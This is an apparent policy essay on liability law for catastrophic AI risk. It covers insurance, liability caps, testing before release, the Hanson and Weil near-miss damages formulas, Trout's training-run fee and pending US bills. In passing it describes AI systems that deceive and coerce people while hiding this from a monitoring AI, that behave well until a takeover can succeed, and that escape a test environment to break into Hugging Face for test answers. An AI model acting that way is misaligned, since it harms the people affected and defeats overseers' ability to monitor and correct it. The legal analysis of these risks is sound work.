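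If insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance makes developers less careful. The premium is the same whether or not the developer takes the precaution, and the developer no longer risks its own $50 billion, so it loses even its $25 million incentive. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million in assets that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. It might cut back on inspections and staff training if doing so didn't affect its premium. An insurer could check how an AI developer stores its models, but would find it harder to tell whether the safety team feels free to report bad news.

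A law could require more insurance for more capable models, for example $1 billion for one that only writes ordinary software and $100 billion for one that can design pathogens. Insurers would have to estimate the probability of a disaster to set their prices, so legislators wouldn't have to agree on it. Legislators would still have to agree on how much harm each capability could do, and worried advocates would choose higher figures than sceptics. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, warns that development may move abroad if liability at home becomes burdensome enough.

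A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes companies whose activities are worth their risk. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of losses, but its expected losses might be only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude a smaller firm that was willing to pay the $100,000. Requiring frontier developers to hold $1 trillion would exclude nearly all of them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that compulsory insurance can also exclude firms with few assets.

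Compulsory insurance also depends on insurers being willing to sell it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from ordinary corporate policies. Even if they were willing, US property and casualty insurers couldn't credibly promise to pay for a trillion-dollar AI disaster. All of them together hold a little over $1 trillion in capital, which also has to protect their customers against hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

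### A cap on liability, as for nuclear power

The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to have cover for accidents and limits their liability. Today the operator of a large nuclear plant has to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every owner of a large reactor in the country has to contribute, up to about $160 million per reactor. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest.

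*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. The developer alone would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance up to a cap.

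Making only the developer liable reduces litigation and keeps insurers from paying under many policies for the same event. But it also protects rich investors who might be liable under Erdil's reasoning. Victims would then depend entirely on the developer and its insurance for compensation.

Trout gives several reasons for the cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap well above its assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would make more money available than there is now. Premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less without making them more careful. He argues that the benefits AI could bring to people who don't pay for it justify keeping premiums affordable.

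With a $200 billion cap and an insurer that can observe care, the precaution in the example would be worth $100 million a year to the developer, just enough to cover its cost. It would be worth $25 million to an uninsured developer with full liability, and only $8 million under a cap at the nuclear industry's $16 billion. Trout's condition that the cap be well above what developers could pay is therefore essential. A $200 billion cap may not meet that condition for the most valuable developers, if they would keep much of their value after a disaster.

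Trout's claim about caps above $200 billion depends on which precautions exist. If halving the risk cost $300 million instead of $100 million, it would still be worth $500 million to society, but the developer would do it only if its liability were at least $600 billion. Even if a higher cap only led developers to do less, that could be a good result, because a developer that can't cover its expected harm ought to do less, just as Shavell's utility ought not to build its plant.

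Weil objects that exempting developers from liability is a poorly targeted subsidy, and the same objection applies to a cap. In the example, a $200 billion cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear $800 million of expected harm a year, and a cap is worth most to the developers whose models could do the most damage. A sceptic may still want a cap, because it limits what liability could cost a developer if courts or insurers greatly overestimated the danger.

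It isn't clear who would insure even $200 billion. Most of the nuclear industry's $16 billion in coverage would come from other reactor owners after an accident. There are more than 90 reactors but only a handful of frontier developers. If five developers each promised $10 billion, they would raise $50 billion, and each would be paying for its competitors' mistakes. Trout proposes that the government reinsure or indemnify developers against risks that private insurers can't cover.

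Sharing the cost gives companies a reason to watch each other. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

### Testing before release

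Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have published two versions of an economic model that combines testing with liability. In the earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novel algorithms are more useful but have less certain effects on other people. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a small group. The test reveals exactly how much harm the algorithm does. In the second period, the developer can release or withdraw it.

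In the model, a developer that has to pay for all the harm its algorithm does makes the choices that are best for society. Limited liability means that the developer can never pay more than its revenue from the algorithm. With this limit, it makes the algorithm too novel and may release it without testing. But once the developer knows how much harm the algorithm does, it makes the right choice about whether to release it.

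For example, suppose an algorithm would earn its developer $10 billion, equal to its value to users, and has a 10% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so nobody should release it untested. But a developer that can pay at most $10 billion has an expected liability of only $1 billion, so it releases the algorithm and expects to keep $9 billion.

Now suppose that the government requires a test. If the test shows that the algorithm is harmless, the developer releases it. If the test shows that the algorithm would do $200 billion of harm, the developer would have to hand over all its revenue from a release and would suffer some of the harm itself, so it withdraws the algorithm. Limited liability is enough to deter a harm that the developer knows about, but far too little to deter a 10% chance of the same harm.

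Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that compulsory testing combined with limited liability gives the best possible result whenever testing is worthwhile. The combination does slightly worse when an algorithm is safe enough to release immediately, because testing delays the algorithm's benefits. This policy would suit the argument from disagreement well, since a legislature could require the test without first agreeing on the size of the risk.

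The result depends heavily on the assumption that the test reveals everything. Suppose the algorithm passes but still has a 6% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $12 billion, more than the algorithm is worth, but the developer expects to pay only $600 million and so releases it. A test can also do harm itself, as OpenAI's did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A test on a small group might reveal little about the disasters that worry people most, because an AI system could behave well until it had more power.

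In the 2026 version, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the test leaves some uncertainty, and developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. Liability then fails even if developers can pay in full, because optimistic developers expect to pay too little. Under the best policy, a regulator decides whether the developer must test the algorithm first, limits the number of people in the test, and then approves or refuses a wider release. Limited liability doesn't weaken this policy, which works by restricting what the developer may do. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Project Glasswing as a recent example of a limited release, in which Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks.

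The two versions differ on approval partly because only the 2023 version covers the creation of algorithms. It finds approval insufficient because developers would still create algorithms that were too risky. The 2026 version starts with an algorithm that already exists.

The 2026 version also defines the best result by society's beliefs about the risk, and the regulator acts on those beliefs. In practice, this revives the dispute between sceptics and worried advocates over how large the risk is. For harms that no developer can pay for, the model therefore leads to regulation based on disputed beliefs about the risk, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

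Approval can at least prevent disasters that would leave no court to award damages. Shavell also suggests criminal penalties, since a manager may fear prison even if the company has no more money to lose. But prison, like damages, depends on courts that still work after the disaster.

Liability might still help prevent disasters that cause more harm than the developer can pay for, if courts awarded extra damages for smaller incidents that could have become catastrophes. LawAI accepts that this would fail for any catastrophe that no such incident precedes.

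## Extra damages for near misses

Hanson and Weil both want developers to pay extra after a near miss, an incident that causes limited harm that the developer can pay for but that could plausibly have been a catastrophe. On top of paying for the harm, the developer would pay for the risk it took, in place of the damages that nobody could collect after an actual catastrophe.

### Hanson's formula

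In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson sets the damages at

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the developer owes and H is the harm to the victims. N is the number of the following conditions that helped to cause the harm:

1. the system was improving itself;
2. it acted as an agent;
3. it could do a wide range of tasks;
4. it deceived people intentionally;
5. its owner monitored it negligently;
6. its values had changed greatly;
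7. it fought its owners for control of itself;
8. it stole property that didn't belong to its owners.

The legislature would choose M, which must be above zero, and F, which must be above one. Suppose it sets M at $1 million and F at 3, and a system does $10 million of harm with four of the conditions present. The developer would owe $11 million × 81, or $891 million. It would owe $11 million with none of the conditions present and about $72 billion with all eight. Because M is above zero, the developer would have to pay even if the system hurt nobody. A harmless incident with four conditions present would cost it $81 million.

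A jury using this formula does not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. That suits a policy meant to work despite disagreement about the risk, but people would then disagree about the choice of F instead. For the same $10 million incident, the developer would owe $16 million if F were 1.1 and $110 billion if F were 10.

On AXRP, Weil said that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary, because it gives every condition equal weight and several of them are matters of degree. A court might have to decide whether a system that had written some of its own training code was "improving itself", and with F at 3, finding that it was would triple the damages. The condition about negligent monitoring also brings back the dispute over reasonable care that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

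Hanson's formula also multiplies the harm done, which may have little to do with how close the incident came to disaster. If the same system had done $100 million of harm, the developer would owe $8.2 billion, about nine times as much, even if a catastrophe had been no more likely.

### Weil's formula

Weil wants to charge for the risk itself. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages for this purpose, and he explains the calculation in a follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). The formula is

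S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one claimant. N now stands for the expected harm, in money, from catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm for which victims could collect, so CP/CT is the claimant's share of that harm.

EP measures how closely the claimant's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the harms for which victims could collect damages.

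In Weil's example, an AI system has to recruit people for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. In the version Weil published in August 2024, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, so N is $2 billion. Each participant suffered a hundredth of the total harm, and EP/EA is 1 because all the injuries are alike. Each therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for their injuries.

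EP and EA affect how the claimants share the money, but they don't change the total. Suppose half of the $10 million of harm came from the deception, with an EP of 1, and half from an ordinary dosing error, with an EP of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so of the $2 billion the developer pays, the deceived participants would share about $1.67 billion and the others about $330 million.

A claimant who lost $100,000 doesn't need $20 million, and Weil considers sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. In 2024, Hanson added a similar note to his post, saying that much of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. The developer pays the same amount either way, but victims who keep less of it have less reason to sue.

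### When the near miss is uncertain

A developer deciding whether to deploy a system doesn't know whether a near miss will happen. If q is the probability that one happens and ends in a judgment, the expected cost of a $2 billion award is only q × $2 billion. With q at 10%, that is $200 million, a tenth of the $2 billion expected harm from the catastrophe.

Weil's formula corrects for this if CT means *expected* harm, which is how he defines it. Before deployment, the drug trial's expected harm is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so the punitive award is $200 million per participant, or $20 billion in total. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, which equals N. The same correction works for any q, because the total award becomes N/q.

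Later in the same post, however, Weil writes that estimating CT means estimating how much harm the system has actually done. Under this second definition, CT is $10 million, the total award is $2 billion, and the developer's expected cost falls back to $200 million. His figure of $20 million per participant fits this definition, unless the near miss was certain to happen.

The definition also determines which precautions are worth taking. The table shows how much a developer would save in expected punitive damages if the chance of a near miss starts at 10% and N is $2 billion.

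| Precaution | CT is the harm actually done | CT is the harm expected at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of a near miss, but not of a catastrophe | $100 million | Nothing |
| Halve the chance of a catastrophe, but not of a near miss | $100 million | $1 billion |

Weil intends the formula to reward developers for reducing the catastrophic risk and to give them almost nothing for merely preventing the smaller incidents. Only the definition based on expected harm achieves that. But it requires the jury to estimate q as well as N, and the award grows as q shrinks. A developer with $50 billion could pay $2 billion/q only if q were at least 4%. Below that, reducing the catastrophic risk a little wouldn't lower what the developer paid after a near miss, but preventing near misses would still save it money.

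Weil describes the same limit in terms of how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most that anyone could insure. He told AXRP that insurance policies currently top out at around $10 billion, so they would cover $10 trillion of harm. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, they would cover $100 billion, which probably isn't enough to deter the most extreme risks. A single system can have a high ratio without causing many incidents. For example, a system that is almost certain to cause one near miss and has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe has a ratio of about 500 to 1.

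Extinction is far beyond this limit. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes eight billion deaths a loss of $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Even if a near miss were certain, a developer with $50 billion could pay for no more than a 1 in 1.6 million chance of extinction. Weil illustrates his formula with a system that has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing extinction, for which punitive damages would be $80 billion. Courts tend to value lives somewhat lower than regulators do, but for a worried advocate who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, the damages would still be far more than the developer could pay.

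### What the jury would have to estimate

Juries routinely estimate how much a claimant has lost, but not the harm from catastrophes that haven't happened. Weil suggests using tests of the model to estimate N. For each way a catastrophe could happen, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model was capable of causing it, and then the chance that a capable model would do so. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being able to create a pandemic that does $1 trillion of harm, and a 1% chance of creating it if able. That adds $1 billion to N. The total for all scenarios would be a minimum, because evaluators would probably miss some.

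Sceptics and worried advocates will disagree about these probabilities just as they disagreed in the legislature. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, and he calls estimating the probabilities "a formidable epistemic challenge". But he argues that any programme to reduce AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one. The jury has to decide how much risk one developer took with one system, after seeing how that system failed, rather than how likely AI is to destroy humanity.

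The failure is useful evidence, but Weil's rules restrict what a jury can do with it. N is what a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of training or deployment, given the information the developer had or should have had. In his follow-up post, Weil says evaluators can use the incident to decide which scenarios to study, but shouldn't raise their estimates of a scenario's probability because the incident happened. On AXRP, he allowed some updating, since a failure can reveal what the developer knew or should have known. If nobody could have foreseen the deception in the drug trial, the jury would have to leave it out of the calculation, which may be hard after hearing from 100 injured people.

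Weil also argues that random errors by juries don't matter much if juries are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. If the correct award is $2 billion, and half of juries would award $1 billion and the other half $3 billion, the developer still expects to pay $2 billion.

This argument doesn't help with a disagreement about the risk itself, because nobody can tell whether juries are right on average without knowing the true risk. Suppose the developer's expert puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, the claimants' expert puts it at 1 in 100, and each convinces half of all juries. The awards are then either $10 million or $10 billion, with an average of about $5 billion. That average is 500 times too high if the developer's expert is right, and half what it should be if the claimants' expert is right.

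A sceptic therefore has reason to worry about the cost. Systems might lie, steal and escape quite often even if catastrophe is almost impossible, and each incident could lead a jury to award billions. Inaccurate juries are a different problem for a worried advocate, because a developer can't pay more than it has. If half of juries would award nothing and half would award $100 billion, the average award is $50 billion, but a developer with $50 billion expects to pay only $25 billion.

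A legislature could reduce the variation by writing a simpler formula into the statute. On AXRP, Filan suggested looking for one that approximates Weil's but leaves juries little discretion. Weil thought such a formula would be very useful, but he didn't think anyone yet knew enough to write one.

### Missing and hidden near misses

Hanson expects near misses to be common. Weil's example is a failed takeover in which a system scams people online to gather resources, and perhaps seizes the server it runs on, before someone shuts it down. He also points out that extra damages can work even if no near miss happens, because developers who expect near misses to be likely and expensive may prevent them all.

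The scheme fails if developers expect no near misses. A system capable enough to take over might behave well until it was sure of succeeding, and then its first harmful act would be the catastrophe. Weil concedes that developers and insurers who were confident there would be no warning could rationally take far too much risk, but he doubts that they could be so confident. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, and a developer can't be sure which it has built. Given strong evidence that warnings were unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval before models are released.

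Developers might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, a developer could train its system never to lie to patients but leave it just as willing to lie to the engineers who test it. Weil acknowledged this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and said the formula should therefore put a lot of weight on EP, which would direct the largest awards to incidents closely connected to the catastrophic risk. But nobody has measured that connection, so a jury would have to rely on experts for EP too.

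A developer could hide an incident instead of preventing it. In the drug trial, hiding the deception would save the company $10 million under ordinary damages and $2.01 billion under Weil's scheme. Ramakrishnan warns that liability already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Weil's formula could strengthen this effect, because an alarming internal test result is evidence that the developer knew the risk was high. The developer couldn't lower the award by skipping tests that any careful company would run, but it could avoid more ambitious safety research, much of which society depends on developers to do.

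### Limits on punitive damages in US law

US courts award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. The company in the drug trial presumably thought its system would behave as intended, so it would owe none under current law. But Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that knew its model was very likely to malfunction and released it anyway might well have to pay them.

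The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the size of punitive awards. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Court rejected a punitive award of $2 million on top of $4,000 in compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million on top of $1 million, and said that few awards with a ratio far above single digits would be constitutional. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the participants would share $90 million instead of $2 billion, and the developer would pay for less than 5% of the risk.

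*TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993) is more favourable to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of only $19,000 in compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury can't punish a defendant for harm to people who aren't part of the case, and explained that the potential harm in its earlier decisions meant harm to the claimant. Almost all of the harm in Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe would fall on people other than the claimant.

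Weil doesn't expect courts to remove these obstacles. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a defendant escapes liability, whether or not it acted maliciously. Courts haven't adopted the idea. Weil adds that judges couldn't drop the malice requirement for AI alone, and that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from unrealised risks. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement by statute. The statute would also give developers notice of what they might owe, which would resolve the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice but not the objection in *Philip Morris* to punishing a defendant for harm to others.

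### Trout's fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects to Weil's scheme partly because juries would base awards on rough estimates, so developers would learn very little from them about which risks to reduce. A developer might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. Trout proposes that the government charge for the risk in advance.

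Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to buy cover from the government, paying a fee for each training run. Trout measures size by "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $2 billion. The developer would owe it whether or not a near miss happened, so hiding incidents or preventing only the small ones would not directly save money. The scheme also doesn't require a claimant or punitive damages.

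A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular, perhaps yearly, survey of independent experts and the developers. To encourage honest answers, Trout proposes paying respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a particular disaster, and respondents predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. In Prelec's scoring, an answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. People who said yes score log(30/20), or about 0.41, and people who said no score log(70/80), or about −0.13.

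This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually expect yes to be more common than other people predict. She therefore does best by giving her true opinion, as long as she believes enough of the others will be honest too.

Developers would have reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout would either make the survey payments large enough to outweigh this incentive or ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. In the second case, a developer might exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. He would also make sure most respondents were independent, fine those who colluded, reward whistleblowers, and ban participants from running their own surveys shortly before the official one. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

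Even if the method works perfectly, it reveals only what people honestly believe. Sceptics and worried advocates already believe what they say, so their disagreement remains. Someone still has to choose whom to survey and how to combine the answers. With answers as skewed as those in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a fee based on the mean would be more than three times as high as one based on the median.

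Trout's fee, which is based on effective compute, also does little to reward an individual developer for being careful. He criticises the fees that nuclear operators paid for government cover for a similar weakness. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. Suppose five developers train models of the same size and each pays a $2 billion fee. One of them could spend $500 million to halve its own risk, and the reduction would be worth $1 billion to society. If the experts estimate the average risk for models of that size, their estimate falls by only a tenth. The developer would save $200 million on its fee, which is less than the precaution costs, so it doesn't take the precaution.

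Trout would use some of the revenue to make safety research cheaper for developers. Under quadratic financing, the government adds to private contributions, and adds more when many contributors support a project. The standard formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the result. A project with one $4 million contribution gets no government money, while four contributions of $1 million bring a project's total to $16 million. Ordinary liability doesn't reward a developer for discoveries that make its rivals safer, so the subsidy would provide a missing incentive.

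Trout himself says his scheme amounts to a tax on the risk. It therefore has the tax's main disadvantage, that the government must settle on an estimate of the risk before it can charge anyone. Weil's scheme at least postpones that estimate until something has gone wrong.

### How the schemes would treat the Hugging Face break-in

Weil applied his proposal to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, arguing that courts should consider punitive damages in such cases, in proportion to the uninsurable risk. He gave no figure and accepted that the risk may have been small, because the evidence suggested that OpenAI's models were only trying to get the answers to their test. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, and the models had escaped from their test environment, so only their narrow goal still prevented something worse.

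Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million (an invented figure) and was the only victim. If the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe was 1 in 100,000, Weil's formula gives $10 million in punitive damages, taking CT as the harm actually done. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, it gives $1 billion. The models' narrow goal supports the lower probability and the failure of the other safeguards supports the higher one, but a jury could not derive the probability from either.

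Hanson's formula gives a similarly wide range. The models acted as agents, could do many kinds of task and took data that didn't belong to OpenAI, so at least three of his conditions arguably apply. With M at $1 million and F at 3, OpenAI would owe $162 million. Lawyers could also argue about whether escaping from the test environment counts as fighting for control, whether cheating on a test counts as deception, and whether OpenAI monitored the models negligently. If those three conditions also applied, OpenAI would owe about $4.4 billion.

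Under current law, it would probably owe no punitive damages, because negligence would be hard to prove and recklessness even harder. The prospect of $1 billion might also give Hugging Face a reason to sue.

Under Trout's scheme, OpenAI would have paid when it trained the models, even though it had never released the one mainly responsible. But a fee based on effective compute would have been the same whether or not OpenAI later reduced the safeguards, so it would have given the company no reason to keep them. After the break-in, experts would probably have raised their estimates in the next survey. Fees would have gone up for every developer training models of that size, including those uninvolved in the break-in.

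## What each side accepts once the terms are written

If the argument from disagreement works, sceptics and worried advocates should be able to support the same liability law. They seemed to in the autumn of 2026, though people can all favour "liability" while having different laws in mind. After AI agents had broken into companies and government websites, the New York Times article in The Indian Express named three very different people who thought AI companies were liable: Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump; and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

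### What the endorsements mean

Yudkowsky set the most demanding condition, which was worldwide enforcement. Hanson had proposed strict liability, extra damages for near misses and compulsory insurance. In a reply that Hanson added to his Overcoming Bias post, Yudkowsky wrote, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." He didn't say it would be enough, and a law that only one country enforced wouldn't meet his condition. His reply also isn't evidence that he would accept American negligence law.

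Khan was talking about existing law. She wrote that law enforcers "already have authority to charge companies and their CEOs" over dangerous, unvetted or defective products, and that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". This mainly means government enforcement, some of which has begun. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that an outside group has approved. Such an order would work more like a licensing rule than a duty to pay for harm.

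Sacks prefers product liability. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to do so but to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. He also rejected the companies' request for relief from antitrust law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks is sceptical of the fears about AI, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

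Product liability can mean something close to negligence. US courts usually hold a manufacturer strictly liable if one item, such as a toaster with a loose wire, leaves the factory in worse condition than the rest. If the whole line is badly designed, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is much like asking whether the manufacturer was careful. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so most claims against its developer would concern its design or the lack of a warning.

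Huang's position is less clear. Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein* reports him saying that companies should hold back products they aren't confident in, and that market forces would lead them to do so. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he added. He was talking about testing, not lawsuits. If he also supports liability, these remarks suggest he means existing negligence law.

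The Trump administration takes a similar position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". That could describe strict liability, but Bessent and Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the same article, Weil warned that an agent might do something the law would punish a person for, without anyone being held responsible. The main US hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent. If Weil is right, supporting only existing law means supporting no liability in those cases.

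### How much fault a claimant must prove

The bills before Congress differ most clearly on whether a careful developer should pay for harm. A sceptic has reason to prefer a negligence standard because it probably costs less if AI is safe. A worried advocate has reason to prefer strict liability because it covers more of the danger.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* explains that it would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of claimants, and state and federal attorneys general sue developers. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* lists four grounds for a claim:

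1. the developer designed the system carelessly;
2. it gave careless instructions or warnings;
3. it broke an express promise about the system;
4. the system had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

Only the claim for a dangerous defect is strict. For careless design, the claimant also has to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible when the developer sold or distributed the system. The bill is fairly moderate by the standards of the liability debate, but the libertarian magazine Reason still rejected it. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools, and quotes the bill's definition of harm, which includes "mental or psychological anguish". A definition that broad matters to a sceptic because it would bring in many claims unrelated to catastrophe.

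Hawley has since gone further in his public statements than in his legislation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he said that whoever makes a faulty product should pay for the harm it causes. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes this position as strict developer liability. The next day he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make a developer liable only if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. This is a negligence standard, although the penalties include prison.

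Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a strict-liability draft in October 2026. Stanciuc writes that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, published a much longer draft in March, the Trump America AI Act, which would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that claimants wouldn't need to show an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable".

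The table compares these texts with the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design and with two versions of California's SB 813, a law on AI auditors.

| Text | Does taking care protect the developer? | Another important term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Yes for design and warnings, no for a dangerous defect | Customers can't sign away their rights | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
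| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes, if it had reasonable safeguards against hacking | Criminal as well as civil liability | Announced October 2026, not passed |
| Trahan's draft | No | Applies to harm despite reasonable care | Released October 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Yes for negligence claims, no for strict liability claims | Developers and businesses that use their systems can share liability | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
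| Rhode Island S 358 | No, unless the system met the human standard of care | Protects people who weren't using the system | Died in 2025 |
| SB 813, first AI version | Certification is a defence | Private bodies certify models | Replaced by later versions |
| SB 813, as signed | Ordinary law applies, and an audit is relevant evidence | Audits are voluntary | Signed 9 September 2026 |

None of the strict liability texts has become law. PolicyRisk's *S2937* shows that the AI LEAD Act had gained two more cosponsors by the end of August 2026 but had not had a recorded vote. In October, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not passed any federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections. The Hawley–Murphy bill was still pending in November.

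The break-in at Hugging Face shows how these differences would affect a claimant. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might hack, since it was testing their hacking ability. The parties would argue about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is also the difficult question under present negligence law. Under the AI LEAD Act, OpenAI could argue that the model mainly responsible was never a product on the market, because the company had used it only internally. Under Trahan's draft, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had run the test carefully.

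The AI LEAD Act would also affect how companies divide liability among themselves. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, developers couldn't enforce contract terms that waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit liability. Developers are already writing such terms. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Someone who never signed the contract could still sue the provider, but a small company that relied on the AI might have to bear its own losses.

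The act would also leave state law in place except where the two conflict, and would let states protect people more strongly, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out. A worried advocate would welcome that, since a state could still pass a strict liability law. A sceptic who dislikes having fifty sets of rules would get a federal minimum, but most of the differences between states would remain.

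### Why someone worried about AI might oppose strict liability

Some people who want developers held liable for serious harm don't want strict liability for all of it. Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, prefers negligence mainly because AI benefits people who don't pay for it. Another argument concerns safety and starts from the fact that developers differ in how much they can pay.

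Suppose two developers could each cause a $100 billion disaster. The careful one has a 0.1% chance of doing so each year and could pay in full. The reckless one has a 0.5% chance and only $5 billion in assets.

| Rule | Careful developer expects to pay | Reckless developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing | $25 million a year |
| Strict liability | $100 million a year | $25 million a year |
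| Strict liability with full insurance | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |

Under strict liability without insurance, the careful developer pays four times as much as the reckless one, although the reckless one causes five times as much expected harm. This difference could help the reckless developer win customers and investors. A negligence rule avoids this problem if courts can tell which developer was careful, whereas strict liability avoids it only if both developers have to buy insurance and the insurer can tell which one is careful.

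Strict liability may better encourage developers to look for dangers, because a claimant doesn't need an alarming internal test result to win compensation. This advantage disappears if courts also award punitive damages based on what the developer knew.

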